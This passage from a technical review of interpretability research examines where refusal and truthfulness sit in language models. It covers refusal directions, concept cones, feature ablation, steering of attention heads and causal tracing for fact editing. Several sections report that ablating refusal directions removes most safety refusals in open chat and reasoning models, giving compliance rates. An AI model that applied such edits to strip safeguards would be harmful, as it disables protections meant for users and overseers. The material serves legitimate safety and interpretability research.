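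Arditi then tested whether the same six heads were necessary, first by ablating them on a harmful request and then by replacing their outputs with those from a harmless one. The model refused strongly both times, and he concluded that other pathways trigger refusal and that the heads were sufficient but not necessary. Yet subtracting the heads' average signal from the residual stream did suppress refusal, probably because subtraction also cancels what other components write in that direction, whereas ablating the heads removes only their own contribution. As in the either-or circuit, no single route looks necessary, but the direction does because all the routes pass through it.

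The direction also seems to predate the full refusal mechanism. Arditi and colleagues found it in a chat model, then measured it in the corresponding base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse. Harmful and harmless prompts already differed along it. They tentatively suggest that the base model learns to represent harmfulness and that safety training connects this representation to refusal. If so, whatever turns the signal into a refusal is at least partly a product of the later training and need not be in the same place as the components that write the signal. The name "refusal direction" describes what happens when researchers edit the direction, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger instead. The pie experiment fits that interpretation, since the model still identified the request as being about a pie but treated it as harmful. The researchers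 didn't map the components that read the signal, which would require following it through the later layers.

### Whether zero means "no refusal"

Setting the component to zero is a sensible way to remove refusal only if the component is roughly zero when the model isn't refusing. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that this isn't guaranteed, because typical activations often lie far from the origin and a network may have some of a behavior by default. A linear function of the activation has no constant term, so it treats the origin as the point where the behavior is absent. An affine function adds a constant, which allows that point to be anywhere.

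Suppose the component averages 14 on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones. Moving an average harmful prompt to the harmless value lowers the component by 4, but ablation lowers it by 14. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where a full swap to the opposite value is −1, the ablation has a dose of −6. If the averages were 4 and 0, its dose would be −1.

Marshall and colleagues therefore reset the component to its average on harmless prompts and then add a chosen multiple of the difference in means:

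x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + (r̂ · μ₋) r̂ + αr

Here μ₋ is the average activation on harmless prompts, and r is the average on harmful prompts minus μ₋. Setting α = 0 moves the component along r to its harmless average, and α = 1 moves it to its harmful average. The researchers tested this on ten models. The clearest difference appeared in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Ablating the component to zero made the model write strings of numbers and fragments, while resetting it to the harmless average produced coherent text. The researchers found from the model's activations that ablation to zero was a much stronger edit there than in Llama 2.

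Their method also edits the same layer to induce and to suppress refusal, which avoids the mismatch in the 2024 refusal study. In Llama 3 8B, whether the model refused after the edit depended mostly on α and little on the prompt. Plain addition didn't give this control, because activations that start with a higher component along the direction also end with a higher one. Even so, the best values of α were slightly below 0 and slightly above 1. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be imperfect or that removing it doesn't erase all the information about refusal.

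How much this undermines the 2024 result depends on where harmless prompts lie along the refusal direction in the models it tested. Arditi reported that the component is approximately zero for most harmless prompts and strongly positive for harmful ones. In such models, ablation nearly replaces the harmful value with the harmless one, and the affine correction changes little. That may explain why their replies were coherent after ablation. The argument matters more for applying the method elsewhere, because a researcher who ablates to zero without checking the harmless average can't tell whether the model lost its refusals or was pushed into a state that no prompt produces.

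### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. A chat model without one must decide whether to refuse by the time it writes the first word of its reply, but a reasoning model can decide at any point in the chain. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) examined four open models: Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and two that DeepSeek trained to imitate a larger model.

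They first had each model write five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, and scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. In the DeepSeek model built on Llama, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.212 among answers to the same prompt and 0.108 among answers that shared a chain. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the chain of thought nearly determined the outcome. On prompts where the chain mattered most, the first sentence often determined the outcome in the DeepSeek model, while in GPT-OSS-20B the decision formed more gradually. Refusal therefore depends partly on text that the model writes and then reads back, so localizing it involves positions in the output as well as layers.

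Yamaguchi and colleagues then built two refusal directions for each model, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the chain of thought, and ablated each. The second and third numerical columns below give the share of 487 test prompts that the model still refused. The last two give the average compliance score on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused.

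| Model | Refused, no edit | Refused, chain direction ablated | Refused, prompt direction ablated | Compliance on 24 prompts, chain direction | Compliance on 24 prompts, prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (Llama-8B) | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek (Qwen-7B) | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 0.52 | 0.56 |

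The refusal rate drops about as much in GPT-OSS-20B as in Llama-3 8B. The result is weaker on the 24 prompts, where compliance averages between 0.5 and 0.6 in two of the models. The researchers conclude that ablation is less reliable in reasoning models. The comparison is loose because the 2024 study counted stock phrases and harmful content, while this one graded how specific and convincing each answer was.

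The side effects are the stronger evidence against a clean separation. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the edited models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and general reasoning problems. Performance typically fell by 5% to 30% of its original level, and only two of the comparisons showed no loss. In GPT-OSS-20B, ablating the direction from the end of the prompt raised the share of unfinished replies from 2.4% to 39.9%, and some chains of thought turned into endless loops or gibberish. For the earlier chat models, they describe the loss of general ability as negligible.

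When removing a direction impairs a model's mathematics as well as its refusals, the necessity test no longer isolates refusal. The model may use the direction for general reasoning, or the average difference between refused and accepted prompts may include features unrelated to refusal. The two directions from the same model had low cosine similarity, yet ablating either one cut refusals sharply, which the researchers interpret as evidence that several directions contribute to refusal. They ran only the removal test, so they did not establish whether adding either direction would make a reasoning model refuse a harmless request.

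## Directions that induce refusal but are not needed for it

Adding a direction can make a model refuse almost everything, even when removing the same direction leaves nearly all of its refusals in place. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* by adding and removing 11 refusal directions in each of three chat models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

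Chat models refuse requests for many reasons besides harm, and the team sorted prompts from four public datasets into 11 kinds by reason. Six kinds concern safety, policy or professional limits, such as requests for help with crimes or for unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do. "Unsupported" requests ask for tasks such as transcribing a recording, and "humanizing" requests treat the model as a person with a body and a past. "Incomplete" and "indeterminate" requests are too vague or ambiguous to answer. The last kind comes from a dataset that tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For each kind, the team took the difference in means between 32 prompts that the model refused and 32 benign prompts that it answered.

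The resulting directions differ a good deal, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma. The hate speech and crime directions had a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and wrongly refused prompts were almost orthogonal, at −0.06. Sampling error doesn't explain the differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had an average similarity of at least 0.97.

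### Adding and removing the same directions

To test addition, Joad and colleagues used 100 prompts that a model should decline and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each set. To test removal, they ablated each direction on a separate pool of prompts that the models had refused. The table gives the share of the 100 prompts that the model declined after addition, and the share of refusals that disappeared after removal. It omits the direction for wrongly refused prompts because the paper gives two sets of removal figures for it (e.g. 73.5% and 91.8% on Qwen).

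| Direction built from | Gemma, added | Gemma, removed | Llama, added | Llama, removed | Qwen, added | Qwen, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing requests | 100% | 0.4% | 88% | 19.5% | 96% | 1.3% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 0.0% | 65% | 17.6% | 50% | 1.3% |
| Indeterminate requests | 96% | 1.3% | 97% | 22.3% | 97% | 2.6% |
| Unsupported requests | 98% | 3.1% | 92% | 14.5% | 97% | 0.9% |
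| Unqualified advice | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 19.5% | 97% | 8.2% |
| Inappropriate topics | 100% | 1.3% | 99% | 16.0% | 97% | 2.2% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 0.4% | 100% | 19.1% | 97% | 6.5% |
| Crimes | 100% | 14.1% | 100% | 39.1% | 97% | 48.3% |
| Safety (CoCoNot dataset) | 100% | 0.4% | 100% | 32.0% | 93% | 59.5% |
| Safety (WildGuardMix dataset) | 100% | 1.8% | 99% | 14.1% | 94% | 12.5% |

Every direction induced refusal in Gemma, and nearly every one did in the other two models. The exception is the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rate at its starting value of 50%. The Llama removal figures may be too high. According to the paper's detailed table, those test prompts were ones a Qwen model had refused, so Llama may have answered some of them without any edit.

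Adding the directions didn't make the models better at refusing only the prompts that deserved it. Refusals of benign prompts rose from 50% to between 93% and 100% in Gemma and between 70% and 100% in Llama. In Qwen, ten of the directions raised them to between 90% and 100%, while the direction for incomplete requests left them at 47%. Joad and colleagues compare steering to a single control knob that makes the model refuse more of everything. The comparison fits best at high strength. At a lower strength in Gemma, all 11 directions produced refusal rates of 91% to 99% on the prompts that deserved refusal, but their effects on benign prompts differed. The four directions for humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests led Gemma to refuse 38% to 40% of benign prompts, compared with 56% to 82% for the other seven.

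The directions also changed how the models refused. With the humanizing direction added, all of Gemma's refusals appealed to its own limitations, according to a language model judge. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered this way replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of Gemma's refusals said the request was unclear. The pattern was weaker elsewhere, and the humanizing direction mostly produced ordinary safety refusals in Llama and Qwen.

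### Why a direction can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose that later layers refuse according to the activation's component along one unit direction c, and that an experimenter has found a different direction r̂ at an angle θ to it. Adding αr̂ raises the component along c by α cos θ. If r̂ matches c poorly, a larger α makes up for it. Ablation has no such setting. If the activation on a refused prompt is s times c, ablating r̂ leaves a component of

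s(1 − cos²θ)

With cos θ = 0.5, adding 10r̂ raises the component along c by 5, but ablating r̂ removes only a quarter of that component. The humanizing direction in Gemma has a similarity of 0.23 to the WildGuardMix safety direction. If the WildGuardMix direction were c, ablating the humanizing direction would remove about 5% of the component along c. A direction that is only partly aligned with what the later layers respond to can therefore be sufficient at high strength while the model barely depends on it.

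This can't be the whole explanation. Ablating the WildGuardMix direction removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, even though it is the closest of the 11 to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. The model may also reach refusal by another route, as in the either-or circuit, where removing one of two sufficient inputs leaves the output unchanged.

### The directions that do remove refusals

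Joad and colleagues report one more direction per model that removed most refusals (87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma). In the main text, they describe it as built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt and treat the result as evidence that the kinds share a common component.

The paper's appendix doesn't support that description. There, the Qwen figure comes from a direction built only from WildGuardMix prompts, and the Llama and Gemma figures are the best of five random draws from a mixture that the team had filtered further. Directions built by sampling evenly from all 11 kinds removed an average of 35.0% of refusals in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma. The five draws in Qwen ranged from 16.8% to 63.8%.

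The corrected figures still show that each model has some single direction whose removal stops most of the refusals in the pool. They don't show that this works because the kinds of prompt are mixed. In Qwen, removing one of two directions built from safety prompts in the same dataset stopped either 12.5% or 87.1% of refusals, depending on how the team had selected about 30 prompts. The effect of adding a direction was much less sensitive to the choice of prompts. When the team rebuilt Gemma's directions from up to 128 prompts per kind, the refusal rates after addition changed by at most 4 percentage points.

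The main text and the pooled table also seem inconsistent about safety refusals. According to the text, ablating a "safety-derived" direction sharply reduces them, while models still refuse humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. In the table, ablating the WildGuardMix safety direction removes few refusals in any model.

The mix of prompts doesn't resolve this. The pool includes non-safety requests, but the WildGuardMix direction removed only 2.5% of Gemma's refusals even on the content-policy prompts alone. The experiment behind the text used prompts that Gemma had refused and reused them for Llama and Qwen, so a low refusal rate in those two models needn't mean that ablation removed any refusals. Gemma itself, however, refused 0% to 15% of the safety and policy prompts after ablation, and ablating the direction in the table can't have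 produced rates that low.

The two experiments therefore probably used different directions. The paper doesn't specify which direction the experiment in the text used. A likely candidate is the one built from the other selection of WildGuardMix prompts, which removed 95.7% of Gemma's content-policy refusals and 25.0% of the rest. The match is only approximate, since the experiment in the text removed more than half of the non-safety refusals.

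### How this fits the single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues kept only the candidate that did best on both tests, whereas Joad and colleagues also kept those that failed. The newer results are compatible with the earlier claim, but they show that passing the addition test does little to predict whether a direction will pass the removal test. An experimenter who had only added the humanizing direction to Gemma would have seen a 100% refusal rate, with no sign that ablating it would remove only 0.4% of refusals.

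The earlier study also tested harmful requests, for which a single direction works best. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues' most effective direction removed 96.9% of refusals of content-policy prompts but only 40.6% of refusals of the other four kinds. The 2024 result is therefore better read as a finding about refusal of harmful requests than about refusal in general.

### Concept cones

Besides finding several independent refusal directions, the researchers in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* used optimization to look for whole regions of activation space in which every direction induces refusal when added and stops it when ablated, with little effect on answers to harmless prompts. They call these regions concept cones. Given N unit vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another, the cone contains every mixture

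r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. Each of the two passes both tests, although their cosine similarity is 0, and so does every direction in between.

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest samples had less effect, so the claim that every direction works holds only loosely for the largest cones. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because a wider residual stream (5,120 numbers per position in one model, 1,536 in another) has room for more distinct directions.

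It would be natural to take directions at right angles for separate mechanisms. If r̂ and v̂ are orthogonal, ablating v̂ leaves the component along r̂ exactly as it was:

r̂ · (x − (v̂ · x)v̂) = r̂ · x

But the equation holds only at the layer of the edit. Later layers compute new outputs from the altered activation, and in Gemma 2 2B, ablating either of two orthogonal refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. The researchers therefore used a stricter test than orthogonality to search for independent directions. Ablating several of the independent directions together stopped more refusals than ablating fewer, whereas combining difference-in-means directions from several layers brought no such gain. They infer that the independent directions affect different mechanisms. They also found that the wording of a prompt can suppress one of these directions.

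The researchers optimized all the directions toward the same target replies, which they had generated by adding or ablating the difference in means. This weakens the case for distinct mechanisms, and they acknowledge that it may limit how distinct the resulting mechanisms are. The search rewards any direction that reproduces the effects of those edits, so it could find several directions that act through the same downstream process. The size of a cone therefore measures the range of edits that later layers respond to, which may be much wider than the range of activations the model uses when it refuses.

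The neuron edits that induce refusal are not unique either. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of ranking neurons by their importance to refusal in four models. The two methods' top 1% sets shared only 3% to 6% of their combined members, about ten times the overlap with a random selection. Edits based on either set still installed refusal, and the paper concludes that many sparse sets of neurons would work. A researcher with only one ranking would have a set sufficient for refusal and no indication that an almost entirely different set was also sufficient.

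### A shared core of features

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which learn many directions, called features, and represent each activation as a sum of a few of them. The team ranked Gemma's 16,384 features at each of three layers by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each kind of request. About 1,200 features appeared in at least one of the 11 lists, and about 880 appeared in all of them.

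They call the shared features a core and the others a tail. Tail features tend to go with a particular subject or style of refusal, such as requests to translate audio. The 11 directions would then be different weighted sums of largely the same features. Adding any of them activates the core, which makes the model refuse, and the tail affects the wording. If two directions each have half their squared length in the same core and the other half in unrelated tails, their cosine similarity is 0.5, about what the team measured.

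The steering results support the account. Steering with the average of ten features per kind raised the refusal rate to between 71% and 100% in Gemma and between 59% and 100% in Llama, while random sets of features had much weaker effects. The overlap counts are weaker evidence. Only about 91 features are active at a time in a Gemma autoencoder of the same size, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Ten of the 11 kinds also drew their benign prompts from the same pool, which would make the lists and the directions more alike regardless of how the model refuses.

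A feature can also be associated with refusal without causing it. In a small model, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* separated the direction for "I don't know" refusals into features for hedging, officialese, polite phrasing, apology and similar habits of speech. Only one of these features, which writes the opening word of the refusal, accounted for the direction's causal effect.

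Matched prompts also provide evidence for a shared component. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), Son, Kim and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, another asks for something it shouldn't provide, and each has a closely worded counterpart that the model can answer. They computed a direction for each type of refusal in three models and in versions of those models with extra refusal training. The similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues had found a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.31 between the WildGuardMix safety direction and the four non-safety ones, so differences between the prompts may explain some of that lower similarity. The comparison somewhat favors higher similarity in Son and colleagues' results,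 because they report the layer where it was highest and kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended.

They also trained classifiers to tell refused prompts from their answerable counterparts. A classifier trained on safety refusals reached 80% to 86% accuracy on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50%. Because of these results and signs that the types diverge in later layers, they describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. However, the classifiers' accuracy shows only that the activations contain this information, not that the model uses it to refuse.

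### Removing one kind of refusal at a time

If refusals of different kinds of requests share a core, removing features tied to one kind should leave the decision to refuse mostly intact. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested something close to this in Gemma-2-9B. They compared harmful requests with self-reference prompts, such as "What is your system prompt?", which the model also declines. The directions for the two categories had a similarity of 0.25. For each category, they set a few hundred selected autoencoder features to zero at a middle layer.

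Without edits, Gemma refused all 20 prompts in each category. Removing the harm-related features lowered refusals of harmful requests to 55% and left self-reference refusals at 100%. Removing the self-reference features lowered self-reference refusals to 35% and left harmful-request refusals at 95%. Removing random features did not change either refusal rate. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and have long used it to argue that two abilities rely on different parts of the brain.

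These rates come from a program that looks for refusal phrases. A language model acting as judge found a smaller effect. On harmful requests after the edit, it still counted 70% of replies as refusals, 5% as deflections and 25% as neither. On self-reference prompts, outright refusals fell from 65% to 40% while deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Most of the lost refusals became deflections, so the self-reference features affect the wording of the refusal more than whether the model discloses anything. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, removing the harm-related features raised the average score on harmful requests by 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 1.50. The corresponding change on self-reference prompts was 0.20, with an interval that included zero.

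The features did worse in the addition test. Khindkar and Povarova set them to their average values from harmful or self-reference prompts while Gemma answered 50 benign questions. The harm-related features produced 8 refusals and the self-reference features 7, compared with none in 150 trials with random features. Some refusals depend on these features, but at natural strength they rarely cause refusal by themselves. Joad and colleagues found the reverse pattern, partly because they raised the strength of their edits until the models refused almost everything.

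Adding the harmful-request direction to self-reference prompts that Gemma was already refusing changed its wording. Safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for a random direction, and Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time. Some of the rise reflects stock refusal phrasing, since the word list includes phrases such as "I cannot provide". The reverse edit had a much smaller effect.

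Khindkar and Povarova favor the explanation that two separate circuits produce the two kinds of refusal, rather than two detectors feeding one shared mechanism. They note that removing the harm-related features had almost no effect at an early layer and a strong one at the middle layer, while removing the self-reference features had a modest effect at every layer tested. Two detectors feeding one mechanism could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model refuses when a + b reaches 1, where a is 1 on harmful requests and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 on self-reference prompts and 0 otherwise. Removing a stops only refusals of harmful requests, and removing b stops only self-reference refusals, even though one mechanism produces both. If the model computes a and b at different depths, the effects will also differ by layer. At the latest of the three layers tested, out of 42 in the model, removing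 the harm-related features also raised compliance on self-reference prompts by 0.65 points. They attribute this to late layers handling the language of refusal, but a shared mechanism would also be likely to appear there.

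## Editing at randomly chosen places in the network

Most of the refusal experiments compared a chosen direction with random directions at the same place, which shows that the direction matters but not whether the place does. Testing the place requires trying equally good edits at other places. The most direct test of this kind starts from a method that seemed to have found a small group of attention heads responsible for truthfulness.

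### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question has several true and several false reference answers. For every attention head in LLaMA-7B, they recorded the head's output at the end of a question and answer and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from that output whether the answer was true. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time.

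They then kept the heads with the most accurate probes and steered only those. While the model wrote its answer, they added to each selected head's output the vector

ασθ

where θ is the direction of the head's difference in means between true and false answers, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α is a strength they tuned. Their main score multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, since a model that always replies "I have no comment" is never wrong. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

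Comparisons with other edits also seemed to favor the selected heads. In LLaMA-7B, steering them raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for steering all heads and 31.2% for steering the selected heads in random directions. Li and colleagues concluded that a subset of heads seems to play an outsized role in truthfulness, though they did not claim to understand what the edit does inside the model. These comparisons vary the direction and the number of heads, but don't include random sets of heads of the same size as the selected set.

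### Finding the best edit at each place

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch compared steering 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads, chosen with probes, to steering 16 random sets of 16 heads. They computed separate vectors for each set by the same method and tried a range of strengths. The chosen heads scored far better than the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random sets often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

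This comparison is not quite a fair test of whether the 16 heads are special, though the evidence seems strong, because the same activations determine both which heads the probes select and which vectors the experimenter adds. If a head's activations barely separate true answers from false ones, its difference in means is mostly noise, and steering there may fail because the vector is bad rather than because the head is a bad place to steer. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location.

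Their edit changes the model's weights slightly. Each of the 32 heads in a layer produces 128 numbers. The layer joins these into one vector o of 4,096 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix W to get what it adds to the residual stream. Inference-time intervention adds a fixed vector to o before this multiplication. Wang and Veitch instead add to W a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix, so that the layer's contribution becomes

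Wo + (a · o)Wb

The first term is the original output. Wb acts as a steering vector, and the number a · o sets its strength. Training adjusts both a and b, which each contain 4,096 numbers. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch hold the entries of b for all other heads at zero. If a · o is 3 at one token and 0 at the next, the edit adds 3Wb at the first token and nothing at the second, whereas inference-time intervention would add the same vector at both.

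Training uses pairs made of a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻ to the same question x. With π₀ as the original model's probabilities and π as the edited model's, the shift toward the true answer is

g = log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

and training makes (g − 1/(2τ))² as small as possible. The target, 1/(2τ), caps how far the edit should push, which helps to keep the rest of the model's behavior intact. Wang and Veitch tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, so the target ranged from 5 down to 1. A target of 1 means that the true answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the false one as it was before.

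As an upper benchmark, they trained the same kind of change at all heads in every layer. They call this fine-tuning the whole model, although it leaves the MLPs and most of the attention weights unchanged. It scored nearly perfectly on truthfulness and informativeness combined, far better than inference-time intervention. So the earlier finding that steering all heads works worse than steering a few resulted from the vectors used, and doesn't show that truthfulness is concentrated in those few heads.

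### Random sets and single heads

Optimized edits to the 16 heads chosen by probes did about as well as the benchmark. Optimized edits to random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, even though the standard vectors had failed on those same sets.

Because edits to 16 heads might be able to induce almost any behavior, Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment on single heads, drawing 24 at random and optimizing an edit at each. Five were as effective as the benchmark, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. An experimenter who had tested only one of those five would have found that a minimal edit at one head out of 1,024 controls truthfulness about as well as the benchmark does, and might have concluded that the model handles truth in that head.

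The other 19 heads worked less well, so heads do differ in how much control editing them gives. If the sample is representative, roughly 7% (about 70 heads) to 42% of all heads would work as well as the five, allowing for the small number of trials.

With optimized edits, the probe-selected heads still did slightly better than random heads, but only on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead of having the model write its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter for what the model "knows" as opposed to what it writes, but they don't regard this result as rigorous evidence of localization.

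### What the optimized edits can and can't show

An optimized edit measures how much a behavior can be controlled by writing arbitrary values at a location. Many locations that contribute little to a behavior can still be used to control it. In the relay circuit described earlier, forcing any one of the 100 detectors to 50 times its natural output makes the circuit fire, so all of them would pass this test equally well.

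A rough calculation suggests why attention heads could behave similarly. A head in Alpaca can write only to a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Suppose the later layers respond to some direction r̂, and this subspace is oriented at random relative to r̂. Then the best vector the head can write has, on average, a squared cosine similarity to r̂ of 128/4,096, or 1/32, which is a cosine of about 0.18. Writing a vector 5.7 times as long makes up for the poor match. The part of that vector not along r̂ may do damage elsewhere, which would be one reason some heads fail. Consistent with this, Wang and Veitch found that higher learning rates worked better for edits at fewer heads, and they used a rate 20 times as high for single heads as for all heads, although they don't report how large the resulting edits were.

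The result also doesn't show that truthfulness is spread over many heads. Edits anywhere upstream of the relevant computation may offer control, so a compact mechanism in the later layers could respond to edits at many earlier heads. The experiment undermines the inference from a successful edit to a location, because one counterexample is enough for that. Wang and Veitch also mention a narrower conclusion, that truthfulness doesn't appear to be localizable. Their evidence for it is weaker because they tested only sufficiency and never removed a head to see whether the model needed it.

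Their edit is also more powerful than a steering vector because its strength, a · o, varies with the input. As they describe the method, only b is confined to the chosen heads, while a can read from all 32 heads in the layer. A "single-head" edit therefore writes through one head, but its strength may depend on the whole layer. Training could turn a into a small detector for questions that invite misconceptions, in which case the experimenters would have added part of the computation behind the new behavior. Wang and Veitch note that the strength could be constant instead, but they preferred the flexible version as closer to the best possible edit.

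Yin, Ye and Durrett's *LoFiT* (2024) indicates how much of the result remains without that flexibility. They trained offset vectors, each the same at every token, at 3% of the heads in three models. They chose the heads in several ways, including at random. One method trains a scaling factor for each head's output and picks the heads whose factors change most. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions.

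| Model | No edit | Random heads | Heads with accurate probes | Heads with large scaling factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1% | 54.3% | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Fixed offsets at random heads achieved between 61% and 91% of the gain from the best heads, so steering at random heads can work without input-dependent strength. The choice of heads still mattered, most of all in Llama 2-7B. Averaged over these questions and two reasoning tasks, accuracy was 69.4% for random heads, 71.9% for probe-selected heads and 73.4% for the heads with large scaling factors. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that localization helps. Wang and Veitch also saw a small advantage for probe-selected heads on multiple-choice measures like these, so the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions.

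The counterexample comes from one concept in a small model released in 2023. Li and colleagues stress that TruthfulQA covers only a narrow sense of truth, avoiding common misconceptions. Other behaviors may depend more on the location of the edit, and the experiment can't show how many do.

### Beating a random alternative

Wang and Veitch argue that, at a minimum, editing a location must work better than editing a randomly chosen one for the behavior to be localized there in any useful sense. The strongest claim would require showing that the location is unique, or at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require this stronger evidence, because otherwise the behavior could change through unmonitored heads.

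The same minimum can be applied to removal. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports an experiment that selected five of a model's 144 heads for their importance to a copying task and then measured the effect of ablating them on new examples. The effect averaged 0.412 nats (a unit of log probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws matched the selected five. Random heads from the same layers averaged 0.051. The five heads were clearly more important than arbitrary ones, but their importance was not clearly specific to copying, because the effect on copying exceeded the effect on an arithmetic task by only 0.139 nats, within the range for random heads (−0.130 to 0.163).

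### Where facts are stored and where to edit them

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found a similar gap between locating facts and editing them, two years before Wang and Veitch. They used causal tracing, the version of denoising that corrupts the key words with random noise. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise on the subject lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring the clean MLP outputs at one token, across several adjacent layers, brings back some of that probability. The method locates the fact in the layers where restoring the outputs brings back the most.

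Causal tracing had motivated ROME, a technique that makes a rank-one change to the weights of one MLP so that the model states a new, false fact. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default because tracing effects, averaged over many facts, peak in the early to middle layers. But many of the 652 facts that Hase and colleagues traced appeared to be stored at layers 1–3 or 16–20. If editing works by replacing what is stored, an edit at layer 6 should do worse on those facts.

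A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero in most other layers. In a statistical model of edit success across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's edits achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained less of the variance in those cases (58.5% on average), and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained.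 Tracing helped most clearly in a task built to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise.

Hase and colleagues suggest that the model accumulates information about a fact over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. In their view, causal tracing can still show where the model's activations carry the information, but that is a different question from where best to intervene.

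A critic could reply that tracing fails to predict good edits because it mislocates the facts. Zhang and Nanda found that noise can exaggerate the importance of middle MLP layers, though Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by setting activations to zero. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, and as *LACUNA* (2026) points out, checking one localization method against another shows only whether the two agree. That project builds test models in which the developers fix the storage location before the model sees the data. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar controlled experiment on unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget something. The researchers could identify the planted location accurately, but this did not predict which intervention worked better. They add that localization may still be informative, but is not sufficient for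 choosing what to edit.

### Choosing heads by their causal effect

Probes select heads whose activations correlate with a behavior. Heads selected for their causal effect might be better places to steer, and Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, which covers three behaviors (refusing requests, criticizing a user's poem instead of flattering it, and answering in verse) in three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters.

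Their method uses pairs of prompts that differ slightly, such as a question with an instruction to answer in prose and the same question with an instruction to answer in verse. They run the model on the prose prompt, patch in one head's output from the verse prompt, and measure how much more likely the verse answer becomes relative to the prose answer:

effect = log π(verse answer | prose prompt, patched head) − log π(prose answer | prose prompt, patched head)

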